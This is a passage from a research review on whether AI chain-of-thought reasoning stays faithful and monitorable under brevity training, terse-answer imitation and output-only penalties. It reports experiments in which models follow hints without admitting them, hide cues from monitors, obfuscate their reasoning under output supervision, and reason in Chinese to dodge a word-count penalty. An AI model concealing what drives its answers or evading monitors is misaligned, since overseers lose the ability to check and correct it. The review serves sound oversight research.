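The larger models nearly always followed the false step. In the Qwen3 family, the rate rose from 16–18% with 0.6 billion parameters to 97–100% with 14 billion. Small models often failed because they couldn't do the swaps at all. But when Xin counted only problems that models had tracked correctly up to the false step, reliance on that step still tended to rise with size among capable models. Models almost never corrected the error without saying so.

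The two studies differ in several ways that affect the result.

| | Lanham and colleagues | Xin |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Exam-style questions and addition | Following swaps between boxes |
| Change to the chain | Removed it entirely | Replaced one step with a false one |
| Sign of reliance | The answer differs without the chain | The later steps and answer follow the false step |
| Could the largest model do it without writing? | Often | No, with four or more swaps |
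| Size of models | 810 million to 175 billion parameters | About 0.5 to 14 billion parameters |

Both results make sense if models rely on written steps when they need them. A larger model can answer more exam questions without written steps, so the steps matter less on exams. In Xin's experiment, no capable model did better than chance on four or more swaps without written steps, so the larger models needed them too, and were better at using them.

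On problems with only two swaps, the Qwen3 chat models' accuracy without writing out steps rose from 9% to 58% as model size increased. Xin expects models to eventually rely less on short chains as this ability improves. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the range of tasks that need a chain is already shrinking.

Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into a chat model, made little difference in this experiment. On problems the models had tracked correctly, the rates for Qwen3 base models with at least 4 billion parameters and their post-trained versions were within three percentage points of each other. This is evidence against the idea that all post-training makes written steps less important. Xin compared finished models without varying whether their training examples had steps, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of terse answers.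 It also covers only one artificial task, with Qwen3's long reasoning mode switched off. A model that follows a false step might still be doing other computation that it doesn't write down.

The pattern suggests that fine-tuning on terse answers will make a model rely less on written reasoning mainly in tasks that the training teaches it to do without writing. A model trained on thousands of pharmacists' replies might soon be able to answer questions about common drug interactions without writing out steps, but still need to write them out to plan a complicated dosing schedule.

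### Making a model use its steps

Ley and colleagues tried to restore models' reliance on their stated reasoning. They had models write chains of thought, scored each chain by how much the answer depended on it, and fine-tuned the models on the highest-scoring chains. For Llama on TruthfulQA, this raised faithfulness from 0.23 to 0.31. The accuracy loss they report, about 20%, is the difference between the 55% in the table above and the 75% that the model reached after training on bare answers. The model had scored 56% before any fine-tuning, so training for faithfulness left accuracy almost unchanged but missed the improvement that bare answers brought. Developers who care mostly about accuracy would still have a reason to prefer training on bare answers.

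The method didn't work consistently. On the logic questions, training on faithful chains barely raised Llama's score, and training on bare answers raised it far more. On TruthfulQA, putting faithful examples in GPT-4's prompt raised its faithfulness from 0.04 to 0.09 with one way of choosing the examples, but lowered its accuracy from 90% to 81%. Editing Llama's internal activity brought only marginal gains and also reduced accuracy.

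More recent experiments with prompts ran into the same difficulty. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary as it classified short texts as positive or negative. The model wrote about five more steps per answer, but the share of steps it needed barely changed, from 14% to 15%. Asking it to go through the main indicators one by one raised that share from 12% to 21%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

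These costs are easier to understand if the model didn't need the steps, because forcing it to depend on them can replace a reliable direct judgement with a less reliable written one. Jia and colleagues instead change how the model learns during reinforcement learning. In one version, the model writes its chain and answer as usual, but the training update blocks the direct connections from the question to the answer, so it mainly strengthens routes that pass through the written reasoning. In tests on models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, this and related methods made shortcuts more visible in the chain, and in some cases made the models less likely to follow wrong hints.

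### Explanations learned from people

Human text can make stated reasoning unfaithful even when the text leaves out no steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens.

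They analyzed its internal activity and found a different method. One set of internal features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. The same features were active when the model answered in the conversation where it later described carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through whatever internal changes make its answers more accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain mathematics by "simulating explanations written by people" but had to find its own way to do the calculations without writing out steps.

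This interpretation is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary the training text to test it. Their method also gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Claude may have used other routes to the answer that the analysis missed.

If the interpretation is right, adding the missing steps to human answers won't necessarily make a model's explanations more faithful. A model trained on a textbook that explains carrying in full learns to give a good explanation, whatever method it uses to add. Claude's account would score well for both legibility and coverage, and it shows that 95 is correct, but it would be much less useful to an overseer who wanted to predict which sums Claude would get wrong.

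Claude gave its account of the addition after the answer, so the account couldn't have influenced the answer. But steps written beforehand can be made up too. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal signs of an intermediate step, finding the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that left no detectable internal trace. A reader could catch the invented calculation by redoing it, but not by looking for missing steps.

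## Is shorter reasoning harder to monitor?

The last of the four claims about terse answers is that when a model writes less, a monitor loses information it needs. Nobody seems to have tested this on models that learned brevity by imitating people's answers, but several teams have studied short chains of thought. Some compare the short and long chains that models write without being trained to change their length. Others train a model to write shorter chains and check what a monitor can still detect.

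### Long chains can be easier or harder to monitor

Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls roughly how much they reason before replying. Guan and colleagues ran their monitorability tests at different settings, and OpenAI reports that models became easier to monitor as their chains of thought got longer.

OpenAI also trained a family of models of different sizes. A smaller model at higher effort was often nearly as capable as a large one at low effort, and easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing time to reach the same ability, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences. But the pattern makes sense if a larger model does more unwritten reasoning for each word it writes.

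Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, found a similar effect of effort. They gave models cues about what a user would prefer to hear, then measured how often a model followed the cue without admitting it:

unadmitted rate = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose chain admits it)

If 40% of answers follow the cue and half of their chains admit it, the unadmitted rate is 20% of all answers. If three-quarters admit it, the rate is 10%. Raising the effort of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models lowered the rate because more of the chains admitted following the cue, though the models followed it about as often as before. Gema and colleagues warn that a longer chain also contains more text that the judge could mistake for an admission.

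In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic seemed to find that longer reasoning was harder to monitor. In their hint tests, chains that omitted the hint's influence tended to be longer than chains that mentioned it. According to the summary of their result in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

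Both findings can be true, because OpenAI varied the effort while Chen and colleagues compared chains with one another. The invented figures below show how this could happen if a model gets equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

| Effort | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 tokens, hint admitted in 50% | 600 tokens, hint admitted in 20% |
| High | 800 tokens, hint admitted in 70% | 2,400 tokens, hint admitted in 40% |

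With more effort, the model admits the hint more often on both kinds of question. Yet at low effort, the chains where it hides the hint are longer on average (446 tokens) than those where it admits it (314 tokens), because hard questions lead to both longer chains and more concealment.

A model may also need more words to justify an answer it has no good reason to give. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes questions that a model couldn't answer properly because it lacked information. One version of the model refused to answer them, while a version with a budget of 64,000 tokens wrote longer chains of thought and made up reasons to say yes or no. In such cases, the longer reasoning looks more thorough but is less informative to an overseer.

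### What the extra words contain

Testing whether length itself matters requires comparing long and short chains that do the same thing. Wang and Reid (2026) did this for accuracy in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* They had 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired chains that followed the same plan but differed in length by at least half. Another model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden.

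Among pairs of chains with the same plan, the longer chain was only half a percentage point less accurate on competition mathematics across 13 reasoning models. Without this pairing, longer chains looked harmful. In one small Qwen3 model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25, because the model wrote more when it was struggling.

Longer chains did help a group of models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model, by about two points. Wang and Reid examined the additional text in cases where the longer chain did better. Restating or elaborating a point made no difference, but checking did, for example by substituting an answer back into the original equation. In a separate experiment, they padded concise chains with fluent text that contained no reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same.

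These experiments measured accuracy rather than monitoring, but the distinction between length and content applies to monitoring too. A monitor checking for flattery may need to see only one clause, such as "since the user dislikes ibuprofen". Cutting 1% of the model's reasoning could remove that clause, even though a 70% cut could leave it in place.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that doesn't mention something that influenced the answer may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They gave three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters a hint towards a wrong or randomly chosen answer. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention it, but many of those chains still passed other tests of faithfulness. In some settings, replacing the chain with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers,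 so in those cases the model had been using what it wrote. The hint could also influence the answer through a chain that never mentioned it.

They then sampled up to 128 chains for each question to see whether the hint would eventually come up. If c of n hint-following chains mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains does so is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 chains for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, sampling more chains made little difference.

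This measure is generous. If only 8 of 128 chains mention the hint, a single chain has a 6% chance of mentioning it, but a sample of 16 has a 67% chance of including at least one that does. Repeated sampling can show that a model is able to mention an influence, but it doesn't help a monitor that reads only one chain. For that monitor, an incomplete chain is as bad as a misleading one if it omits what the monitor is looking for.

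### How developers reward short reasoning

Long chains cost money and make users wait, so developers have a reason to shorten them. Length pressure is any training signal that rewards shorter chains of thought. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, apply it during reinforcement learning by giving a correct response this reward:

reward = 1 − α σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

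The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of the model's correct responses to the same problem. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how strongly the reward penalizes length. With α = 0.2, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.90, and one that is a standard deviation shorter gets about 0.95. A wrong response of any length gets 0.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model for brevity, with α = 0.1, shortened its average response on competition mathematics from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. The savings were larger on easier problems. Asked for 1 + 1, the original model wrote more than a page of reasoning that was of no value to an overseer, while a model trained for brevity used only a few tokens.

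Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues compared three other kinds of length pressure in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026). In the table, n is the response length in tokens, and R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Method | Reward | Which responses it pushes to be shorter |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | R, after cutting the response off at a fixed limit | Only those that would exceed the limit |
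| L1 | R − α × the difference between n and a target length stated in the prompt | Those longer than the target; it pushes shorter ones to be longer |
| Group length penalty | R + βλ for right answers; R + β × (λ or 0, whichever is lower) for wrong ones | Those longer than the model's other attempts at the same problem |

For the group length penalty, λ compares a response with the shortest and longest in its group:

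λ = 0.5 − (n − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

If the model answers a problem in 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, λ is 0.5, 0 and −0.5, respectively. A wrong answer in 500 tokens gets no credit for being short. Because responses are always compared with the model's own attempts, the pressure to shorten them continues however short they become, whereas ThinkPrune's pressure stops once responses fit the limit.

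Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with each method on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems. They tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made five settings per model and 15 in all. None of the training problems contained cues or hints, so any change in how openly the models discussed them was a side effect.

### Shorter chains and less predictable answers

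Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by how well a chain helps an observer predict the model's other answers. Three predictor models each read a question and the trained model's answer, with or without its chain of thought. They then guessed how the model would answer a similar question. Most questions asked for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had diabetes. If a_no is the predictors' accuracy without the chain and a_cot is their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is:

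NSG = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

Before the brevity training, Olmo3-7B's chains raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%. The chains therefore eliminated 38% of the predictors' errors, for an NSG of 0.137 / 0.358, or 38%. After L1 training with a target of 512 tokens, the chains raised accuracy only from 65.2% to 72.7%, and the NSG fell to 22%.

The NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but not in proportion to the shortening. The group length penalty cut Qwen3-8B's chains by 65% and raised its NSG from 29.8% to 33.1%. It cut Qwen3-4B's chains by 75% and lowered its NSG from 32.7% to 23.0%.

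Most of the decline happened because the models became less consistent. If a model answers yes to a question 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time, however much its chain reveals. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times and calculated the best score any predictor could achieve. If the chains had stayed equally useful relative to this maximum, its fall alone would account for more than half of the decline in 8 of the 11 settings. Changes in NSG also correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

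For example, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and its chains described glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels, and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its chains still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The NSG on these questions fell from 77% to 12%.

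This inconsistency makes the model's next decision much harder for an overseer to predict, but it is weak evidence that the model had begun to leave out its reasons. In principle, a model that decides differently each time could still explain each decision faithfully. Some of the inconsistency may also come from a general loss of ability, since L1 training with the 512-token target reduced accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems from about 90% to below 70% for all three models.

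The chains themselves account for a smaller part of the decline. Lewis-Lim and colleagues looked separately at pairs of questions that the model answered differently. On these pairs, reading the chain lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points even before the brevity training. The training lowered it by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

In one of the misleading chains, the original Olmo3-7B considered a patient's low genetic risk, set it aside, and concluded that glucose was what mattered. All three predictors therefore predicted the same answer for an otherwise identical patient with medium genetic risk, but the model changed its answer from no to yes. The chain was long and readable and mentioned the relevant factor, but it understated that factor's effect on the answer.

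### How a cue disappears from the chain

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability directly by planting cues in questions and having a monitor judge, from the chain of thought alone, whether the cue had influenced the answer. They scored the monitor's judgments using g-mean².

One set of cues revealed what the user would like to hear. For example, a model might have to say whether clean-energy tax credits are sound policy after seeing messages or a browsing history that suggested the user's politics. No trained model's score fell by more than 0.08, although some chains were up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest chains began by summarising the user's profile and then connected it with the answer.

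The other cues presented a wrong answer to a medical exam question as either the view of most colleagues or doctors' most frequent diagnosis. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less on these cues. But with the 512-token target, all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

After training, some models' chains left out the cue more often. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the cue in 6% of the answers that matched it before training, and in 40% after L1 training with the 512-token target. One question described a teenager who developed rigid muscles and a high temperature after surgery. The right answer was the drug dantrolene, but the cue favoured another drug, cyproheptadine. Both versions of the model chose cyproheptadine. The original gave the cue as its reason, while the trained version gave clinical reasons.

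In other models, the chain still mentioned the cue but presented it as confirmation of the answer. The share of such cases in Qwen3-4B rose from 11% to 37%. One chain included the statement that "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma" as the adverse effect, as though the model had reached that conclusion independently.

The monitor's instructions count a cue as detected only if the chain shows it shaping the answer, so they treat these cases the same way. In practice, a cue that appears as confirmation is easier to deal with than one the chain never mentions, because seeing the colleagues mentioned gives an overseer a reason to remove them from the question and check whether the answer changes.

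Qwen3-4B also became easier to influence after L1 training with the 512-token target. Telling it that most colleagues favoured an option made it 21 percentage points more likely to choose that option before training, and 31 points more likely after. The cue therefore changed more answers while the chains revealed less about it.

The user's views may have stayed visible because they are a natural part of the task. A question about tax policy has no single correct answer, and a model has to work out who the user is to tailor its advice to them. On a medical question, the model can always justify its answer by the symptoms instead of the cue. Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two sets of cues differ in several other ways.

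The absolute length of a model's reasoning was a poor predictor of what the monitor would miss. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune training, but it scored 0.49 on the medical cues, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. The amount of shortening relative to the original model was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.68.

How harsh the training is may affect monitorability, as well as how much it shortens the reasoning. On general exam questions, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 490 tokens after training with the group length penalty and 399 after training with L1's 512-token target. These lengths are fairly close, but the model trained with the group penalty was more accurate (85% against 79%) and lost less monitorability on the medical cues. It may be possible to shorten reasoning a good deal without making it much harder to monitor, provided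 that the model can still do the task well.

### Mentioning a hint or relying on it

Other experiments that trained models to reason more briefly have found improvements in faithfulness. In early 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's length penalty, then gave them exam questions with hints. Faithfulness rose as the reasoning got shorter, down to about 15% of its original length for Qwen3-4B.

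They counted a chain as faithful only if it said that the answer depended on the hint. For example, a chain was unfaithful if it mentioned a professor's opinion, promised to think independently and then gave the professor's answer. When they instead counted any chain that mentioned the hint as faithful, they reproduced an earlier finding that length penalties made models less faithful.

The choice of criterion can reverse the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that before training 60 of 100 hint-following chains mention the hint and 20 state that the model relied on it. After training, 45 mention it and 30 state that the model relied on it. Faithfulness has fallen by a quarter if any mention counts, but risen by half if only stated reliance counts. A short chain may have less room for incidental remarks about the professor, but it can still include "the professor suggests A, so A".

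The trained models were also more open than the original when the researchers compared chains of the same length. Under the strongest penalty, about 59% of the improvement remained after they adjusted for the change in length. They couldn't explain the remaining improvement. The rates of openness also depended on whether the hint came at the beginning, middle or end of the question.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues got a less favourable result, which the choice of criterion can't fully explain because their monitor also checked for reliance. They used different rewards and less conspicuous cues, and the serious losses occurred only with L1's lowest target. Arora and Zanette's penalty is gentler in that a long correct response always receives a higher reward than a wrong one.

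*Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that length penalties didn't reliably help or harm a monitor's ability to work out an important hidden fact from the model's reasoning. The comparison allowed for differences in accuracy between models. Penalising the model whenever the monitor was right did make monitoring harder, which suggests that the test could detect a strong effect.

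Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe a length penalty that counted words. Models learned to get round it by reasoning in Chinese, which is written without spaces between words. A change like this could leave every step in place but make the reasoning unreadable to an overseer who reads only English. Length pressure can therefore reduce legibility without reducing coverage.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed it in simple artificial tasks. The disagreement between studies would make more sense if brevity harms monitoring only when the sentences the monitor needs are among those the model gains most by cutting. Researchers can design an artificial task to meet that condition. Ordinary mathematics training contains no professors or colleagues, so it doesn't directly reward a model for leaving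 out mentions of them.

Brevity training can also change the behaviour that overseers are trying to monitor. Zeng, Chen and colleagues found in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) that methods for shortening reasoning often made models less safe, more prone to make things up, or less reliable across languages, though the damage varied between methods. A version designed to protect these qualities shortened reasoning by 19.3% with much smaller losses.

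The studies by Lewis-Lim's team and the two researchers used only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and tested them on answering questions rather than on long tasks with tools. Lewis-Lim's team wanted to include a test in which a model secretly pursues a second goal during a complex task, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't do such tasks reliably. The milder results may not apply to the most capable models, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning chains often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs.

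### Would imitation remove the same steps?

Length pressure and imitation of terse human answers can both make a model write less, but they remove different steps. Length pressure keeps a step if it helps the model get the right answer often enough to justify its length, while people who answer tersely keep the steps their listener needs.

We can calculate the first of these trade-offs for the group length penalty. Suppose a model's responses to a problem range from 500 to 1,500 tokens, β is 0.5, and the model can drop a 100-token step from an 800-token response. Dropping the step would raise the reward for a correct answer from 1.10 to 1.15. If the model was always right with the step, dropping it increases the expected reward as long as the model is still right more than about 96% of the time. The reward doesn't depend on whether a reader could reconstruct the step.

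A pharmacist would instead decide by what the customer needs. The next table applies both standards to different parts of the reasoning a model would do in a pharmacist's job.

| Step | Does the model need to write it to be right? | Does the customer need it? | Under length pressure | In a terse human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ibuprofen as an anti-inflammatory | No | No | Goes | Goes |
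| Working through a complicated dosing calculation | Yes | No, only the result | Stays | Goes |
| Explaining why ibuprofen is unsuitable, when the customer has asked | No | Yes | Goes | Stays |
| Listing several medicines in order to check each one with the customer | Yes | Yes | Stays | Stays |

In the dosing calculation, imitation could do damage that length pressure would avoid. A model that copies the pharmacist's words may skip working it needs to reach the right dose, and then have to guess. This fits the experiment in which researchers deleted lines from school mathematics solutions and the model trained on them became much less accurate. An overseer would see more wrong answers with no working to check, but there wouldn't necessarily be any hidden reasoning.

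Length pressure is more likely than imitating terse answers to make a model reason without writing the steps down, because it keeps rewarding correct answers as the text gets shorter. Studies of length pressure may therefore overestimate how much hidden reasoning a model would learn from imitating terse answers, and underestimate how many mistakes it would make.

Neither standard gives a model a reason to keep an admission of what influenced its answer. A pharmacist who recommends paracetamol because a colleague always does would rarely say so, since the customer only wants to know what to take. The admission also doesn't make a model's answer more accurate. Imitation could suppress such admissions more than length pressure does, because human answers to everyday questions might contain many examples of people not mentioning a colleague's opinion, and mathematics problems contain none.

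Arora and Zanette tried a method between the two. They had a model write eight solutions to each problem, then fine-tuned it to imitate the shortest correct one. Its responses got shorter, but the balance of length and accuracy seemed worse than they could get by cutting the original model off at a token limit. Because the model was imitating itself, every solution had been enough for it to reach the right answer at least once, which isn't guaranteed with a person's terse answer. They compared only length and accuracy, so the result doesn't show what a monitor would have lost.

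Another difference is that the experiments on length pressure shortened the chain of thought, while a terse human answer is an example of a reply. Replies often reveal little about hints to begin with. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched the output of open reasoning models for words that acknowledged a hint, and found them in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero, so a monitor that read only its answers would have lost no acknowledgements if those answers had been shorter. Keyword searches are crude and count mentions that have nothing to do with whether the model relied on the hint, but the gap is very large.

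## Does a terse style of reply spread to the reasoning that precedes it?

A reasoning model could work through the customer's kidneys, blood pressure and pain in its chain of thought, then reply "Take paracetamol instead." An overseer who can read the chain loses very little if imitating people shortens only the reply, but if it shortens the chain too, those steps may not be written anywhere. For reasoning models, the concern about terse answers therefore depends on whether the terseness spreads to the chain. That question doesn't arise for a chat model that writes no separate chain, because the overseer has only the reply to read.

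### Two routes from reply to reasoning

In 2025, OpenAI reported that training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can teach it to misbehave in ways the monitor can't detect. It proposed training only against monitors given the output but not the chain. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, shows that this precaution can fail because a penalty on the output alone can still change the chain. The paper identifies two ways this can happen.

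A terse style could spread from replies to the reasoning before them in two ways. First, the same network writes the chain of thought and the reply, so a habit it learns in one may generalise to the other. Second, the reply depends on the chain of thought, so if certain chains tend to lead to well-scored replies, reinforcement learning makes those chains more common.

Both routes are visible in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Let q be the question, z the chain, y the reply and S(y) a score that depends only on the reply. Training adjusts the model in this direction, averaged over many attempts:

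S(y) × [∇ ln p(z | q) + ∇ ln p(y | q, z)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's weights that most increases the quantity after it. The term with p(z | q) makes a chain more likely when its reply scores well, although nobody scored the chain. The term with p(y | q, z) makes the reply more likely by changing weights that the model also uses to write chains.

Suppose a grader gives one point for a terse reply and nothing for a long one. The model writes a full chain of reasoning half the time and a sketchy one half the time. It replies tersely after 40% of the full chains and 80% of the sketchy ones, so the average score is 0.6. On average, full chains score 0.2 below that and sketchy chains 0.2 above it, so training makes sketchy chains more common even though the grader reads only the replies.

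Imitating terse replies should be able to affect the reasoning only through shared weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies a fixed example instead of trying out its own chains of thought, so a good score can't reinforce any of them. This is an inference, since the paper's experiments used reinforcement learning. If it is right, a developer who rewards terse replies during reinforcement learning has more reason to worry than one who only fine-tunes a model on terse examples.

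### Penalising what the reply says

The researchers tested spillover in three tasks, using Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In each task, they rewarded the model for succeeding and penalised it if its reply contained certain content. They then measured how often the same content appeared in the chain of thought, which they never penalised.

In the first task, the model solved a puzzle and submitted its answer to a checking program. The researchers had randomised the accepted answer, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it in the program's code. They penalised replies that mentioned the "verifier" or, in other runs, replies that a second model judged to mention reading the code. The trained model nearly always submitted the accepted answer, but its chain of thought less often mentioned where the answer came from.

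In the second task, the "correct" answer to each question was random, and the prompt revealed it in a hint, such as a remark attributed to a professor. After training with a penalty for mentioning the hint in the reply, the model still took its answers from the hint but mentioned it much less in its chain of thought.

The third task was to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing out the expanded derivative in the reply. The expanded derivative disappeared from the chain of thought as well. The researchers interpret this as a large change in how the model reasoned. They concede that it isn't concealment, because the penalised behaviour was writing the expansion, and the model had stopped doing that in both places.

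The polynomial result may be the most relevant of the three to terse answers. An overseer would worry if a model concealed cheating, but imitating human brevity is more likely to make ordinary working disappear. In this experiment, a rule about the reply removed a line of ordinary working from the chain. An earlier experiment by the same team, which was even closer to a test of style, penalised the word "detector" in replies to puzzles about which objects set off a detector. In some runs the word disappeared from the chain too.

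However, none of these penalties rewarded brevity itself. The researchers also note that the model could succeed without the material it left out. Their results are compatible with earlier findings that models keep writing the steps they need for the task. If a terse style spreads to the reasoning, it might therefore remove the same kinds of steps as length pressure does.

The paper proposes a remedy for each route. To block the route through shared weights, one model writes the chain and a separate model writes the reply. To block reinforcement, the researchers remove the part of the training update that strengthens a chain because its reply scored well with the output monitor. Training still rewards the chain for success at the task.

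With both remedies in place, spillover disappeared from the checking-program task and the model kept a high reward. In the polynomial task, most of the expanded derivatives returned to the chain of thought without lowering the reward. In the hint test, the two remedies together kept the hint about as visible as it had been without any penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero. Either remedy alone also kept the hint visible and lowered the reward somewhat.

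If imitation affects reasoning only through shared weights, correcting the update would not help, but using separate models could. A developer could fine-tune one model on human conversation to write the replies and leave the model that writes the chains of thought unchanged.

### Fine-tuning reasoning models on replies alone

Imitation can also affect the chain of thought more directly, by teaching the model to skip it. Most collections of example responses contain no chain of thought, so a developer who uses them to train a reasoning model might insert an empty reasoning section before each reply or leave the section out. In both cases, ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to go straight to the reply.

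In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) studied what this does to four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 2,674 chemistry questions whose answers consisted of an explanation and a conclusion. They also tried a simple fix called masking, which inserts an empty reasoning section but excludes it from the loss, so the model isn't trained to reproduce it. The table shows the percentage of responses with a finished, non-empty chain of thought. "Ordinary" means fine-tuning in each model's default format.

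| Model | Chemistry, before | Chemistry, ordinary | Chemistry, masked | School maths, before | School maths, ordinary | School maths, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73 | 0 | 81 | 98 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57 | 0 | 62 | 94 | 59 | 100 |
| Nemotron-7B | 73 | 0 | 75 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 84 | 59 | 62 | 100 | 45 | 69 |

Three of the four models stopped writing usable reasoning chains on chemistry questions altogether. After just 400 training updates (roughly 1,600 examples), Qwen3-8B produced a chain for only about 10% of these questions. Tracking accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the three models' accuracy on chemistry questions rose from about a third to 54%.

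The loss of reasoning was usually greatest on the subject of the training data. When Twist and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mathematics answers instead, its reasoning chains disappeared on mathematics and chemistry but survived much better on programming. A reasoning model fine-tuned on pharmacists' replies might similarly lose its reasoning on questions about medicines first, and an overseer who tested it on code would notice little.

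The masked models learned from the same replies, but training no longer rewarded them for leaving the chain empty, so any remaining effect on the chain presumably had to come through shared weights. In Qwen3, Llama and Nemotron, chains were at least as common after masked training as before it. When trained without masking, these models therefore seem to have lost their chains because they copied the empty ones, not because the style of the replies spread.

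The effect of formatting supports this interpretation. On school mathematics, Qwen3 kept 96% of its chains when the training examples had no reasoning section and 60% when they had an empty one. Llama kept 59% and 100%, respectively. The replies were identical in both formats, so their style can't explain the difference.

Olmo is the exception, since masking restored only part of what it lost in mathematics. Its problem was different because it usually began a chain but broke off before finishing. Training it on examples with chains written by another model made this worse, leaving only 22% of its mathematics chains complete. Since adding reasoning to the examples didn't help, the lack of it can't be the whole cause.

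The experiment has two important limits as evidence about terse answers. First, the chemistry answers contained explanations, so even a model that had stopped writing a chain would probably show some working in its reply. Second, any chain that was finished and not empty counted as valid, so the masked models could have kept writing valid chains while leaving out more steps. Twist and colleagues had a model check 100 of Qwen3's surviving mathematics chains from before ordinary fine-tuning and 100 from after. It judged 94% and 92% correct, respectively, but did not check for missing steps.

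Masking also lowered accuracy. After masked training, Qwen3, Llama and Nemotron answered 42% to 44% of the chemistry questions correctly, about ten percentage points less than after ordinary training. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the ordinarily trained version, which doesn't produce reasoning chains.

In a second experiment, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, 2026) fine-tuned an Olmo reasoning model on medical data that contained no written reasoning. Its average output fell from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy fell from 31% to 24%. They interpret this as a collapse in the depth of its reasoning. Some of the shortening could also have come from reasoning chains that broke off early, as Olmo's did in the other study.

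Their alternative uses two copies of the model. The teacher copy has the example answer in its prompt. The other copy, which doesn't, writes its own response and learns to match the teacher's predictions for it. The example still influences the content, but the model learns from text in its own style, including a chain of thought. With this method, the average output was 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 44%. Training took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

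### Rewarding chains that lead to a human answer

Some training methods combine imitation with reinforcement learning, which opens both routes. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, had models write a chain, then rewarded the chain according to how probable it made a reference answer a:

reward = ln p(a | q, z)

One part of the update reinforces reasoning chains that make the reference answer more likely, and the other trains the model to imitate that answer.

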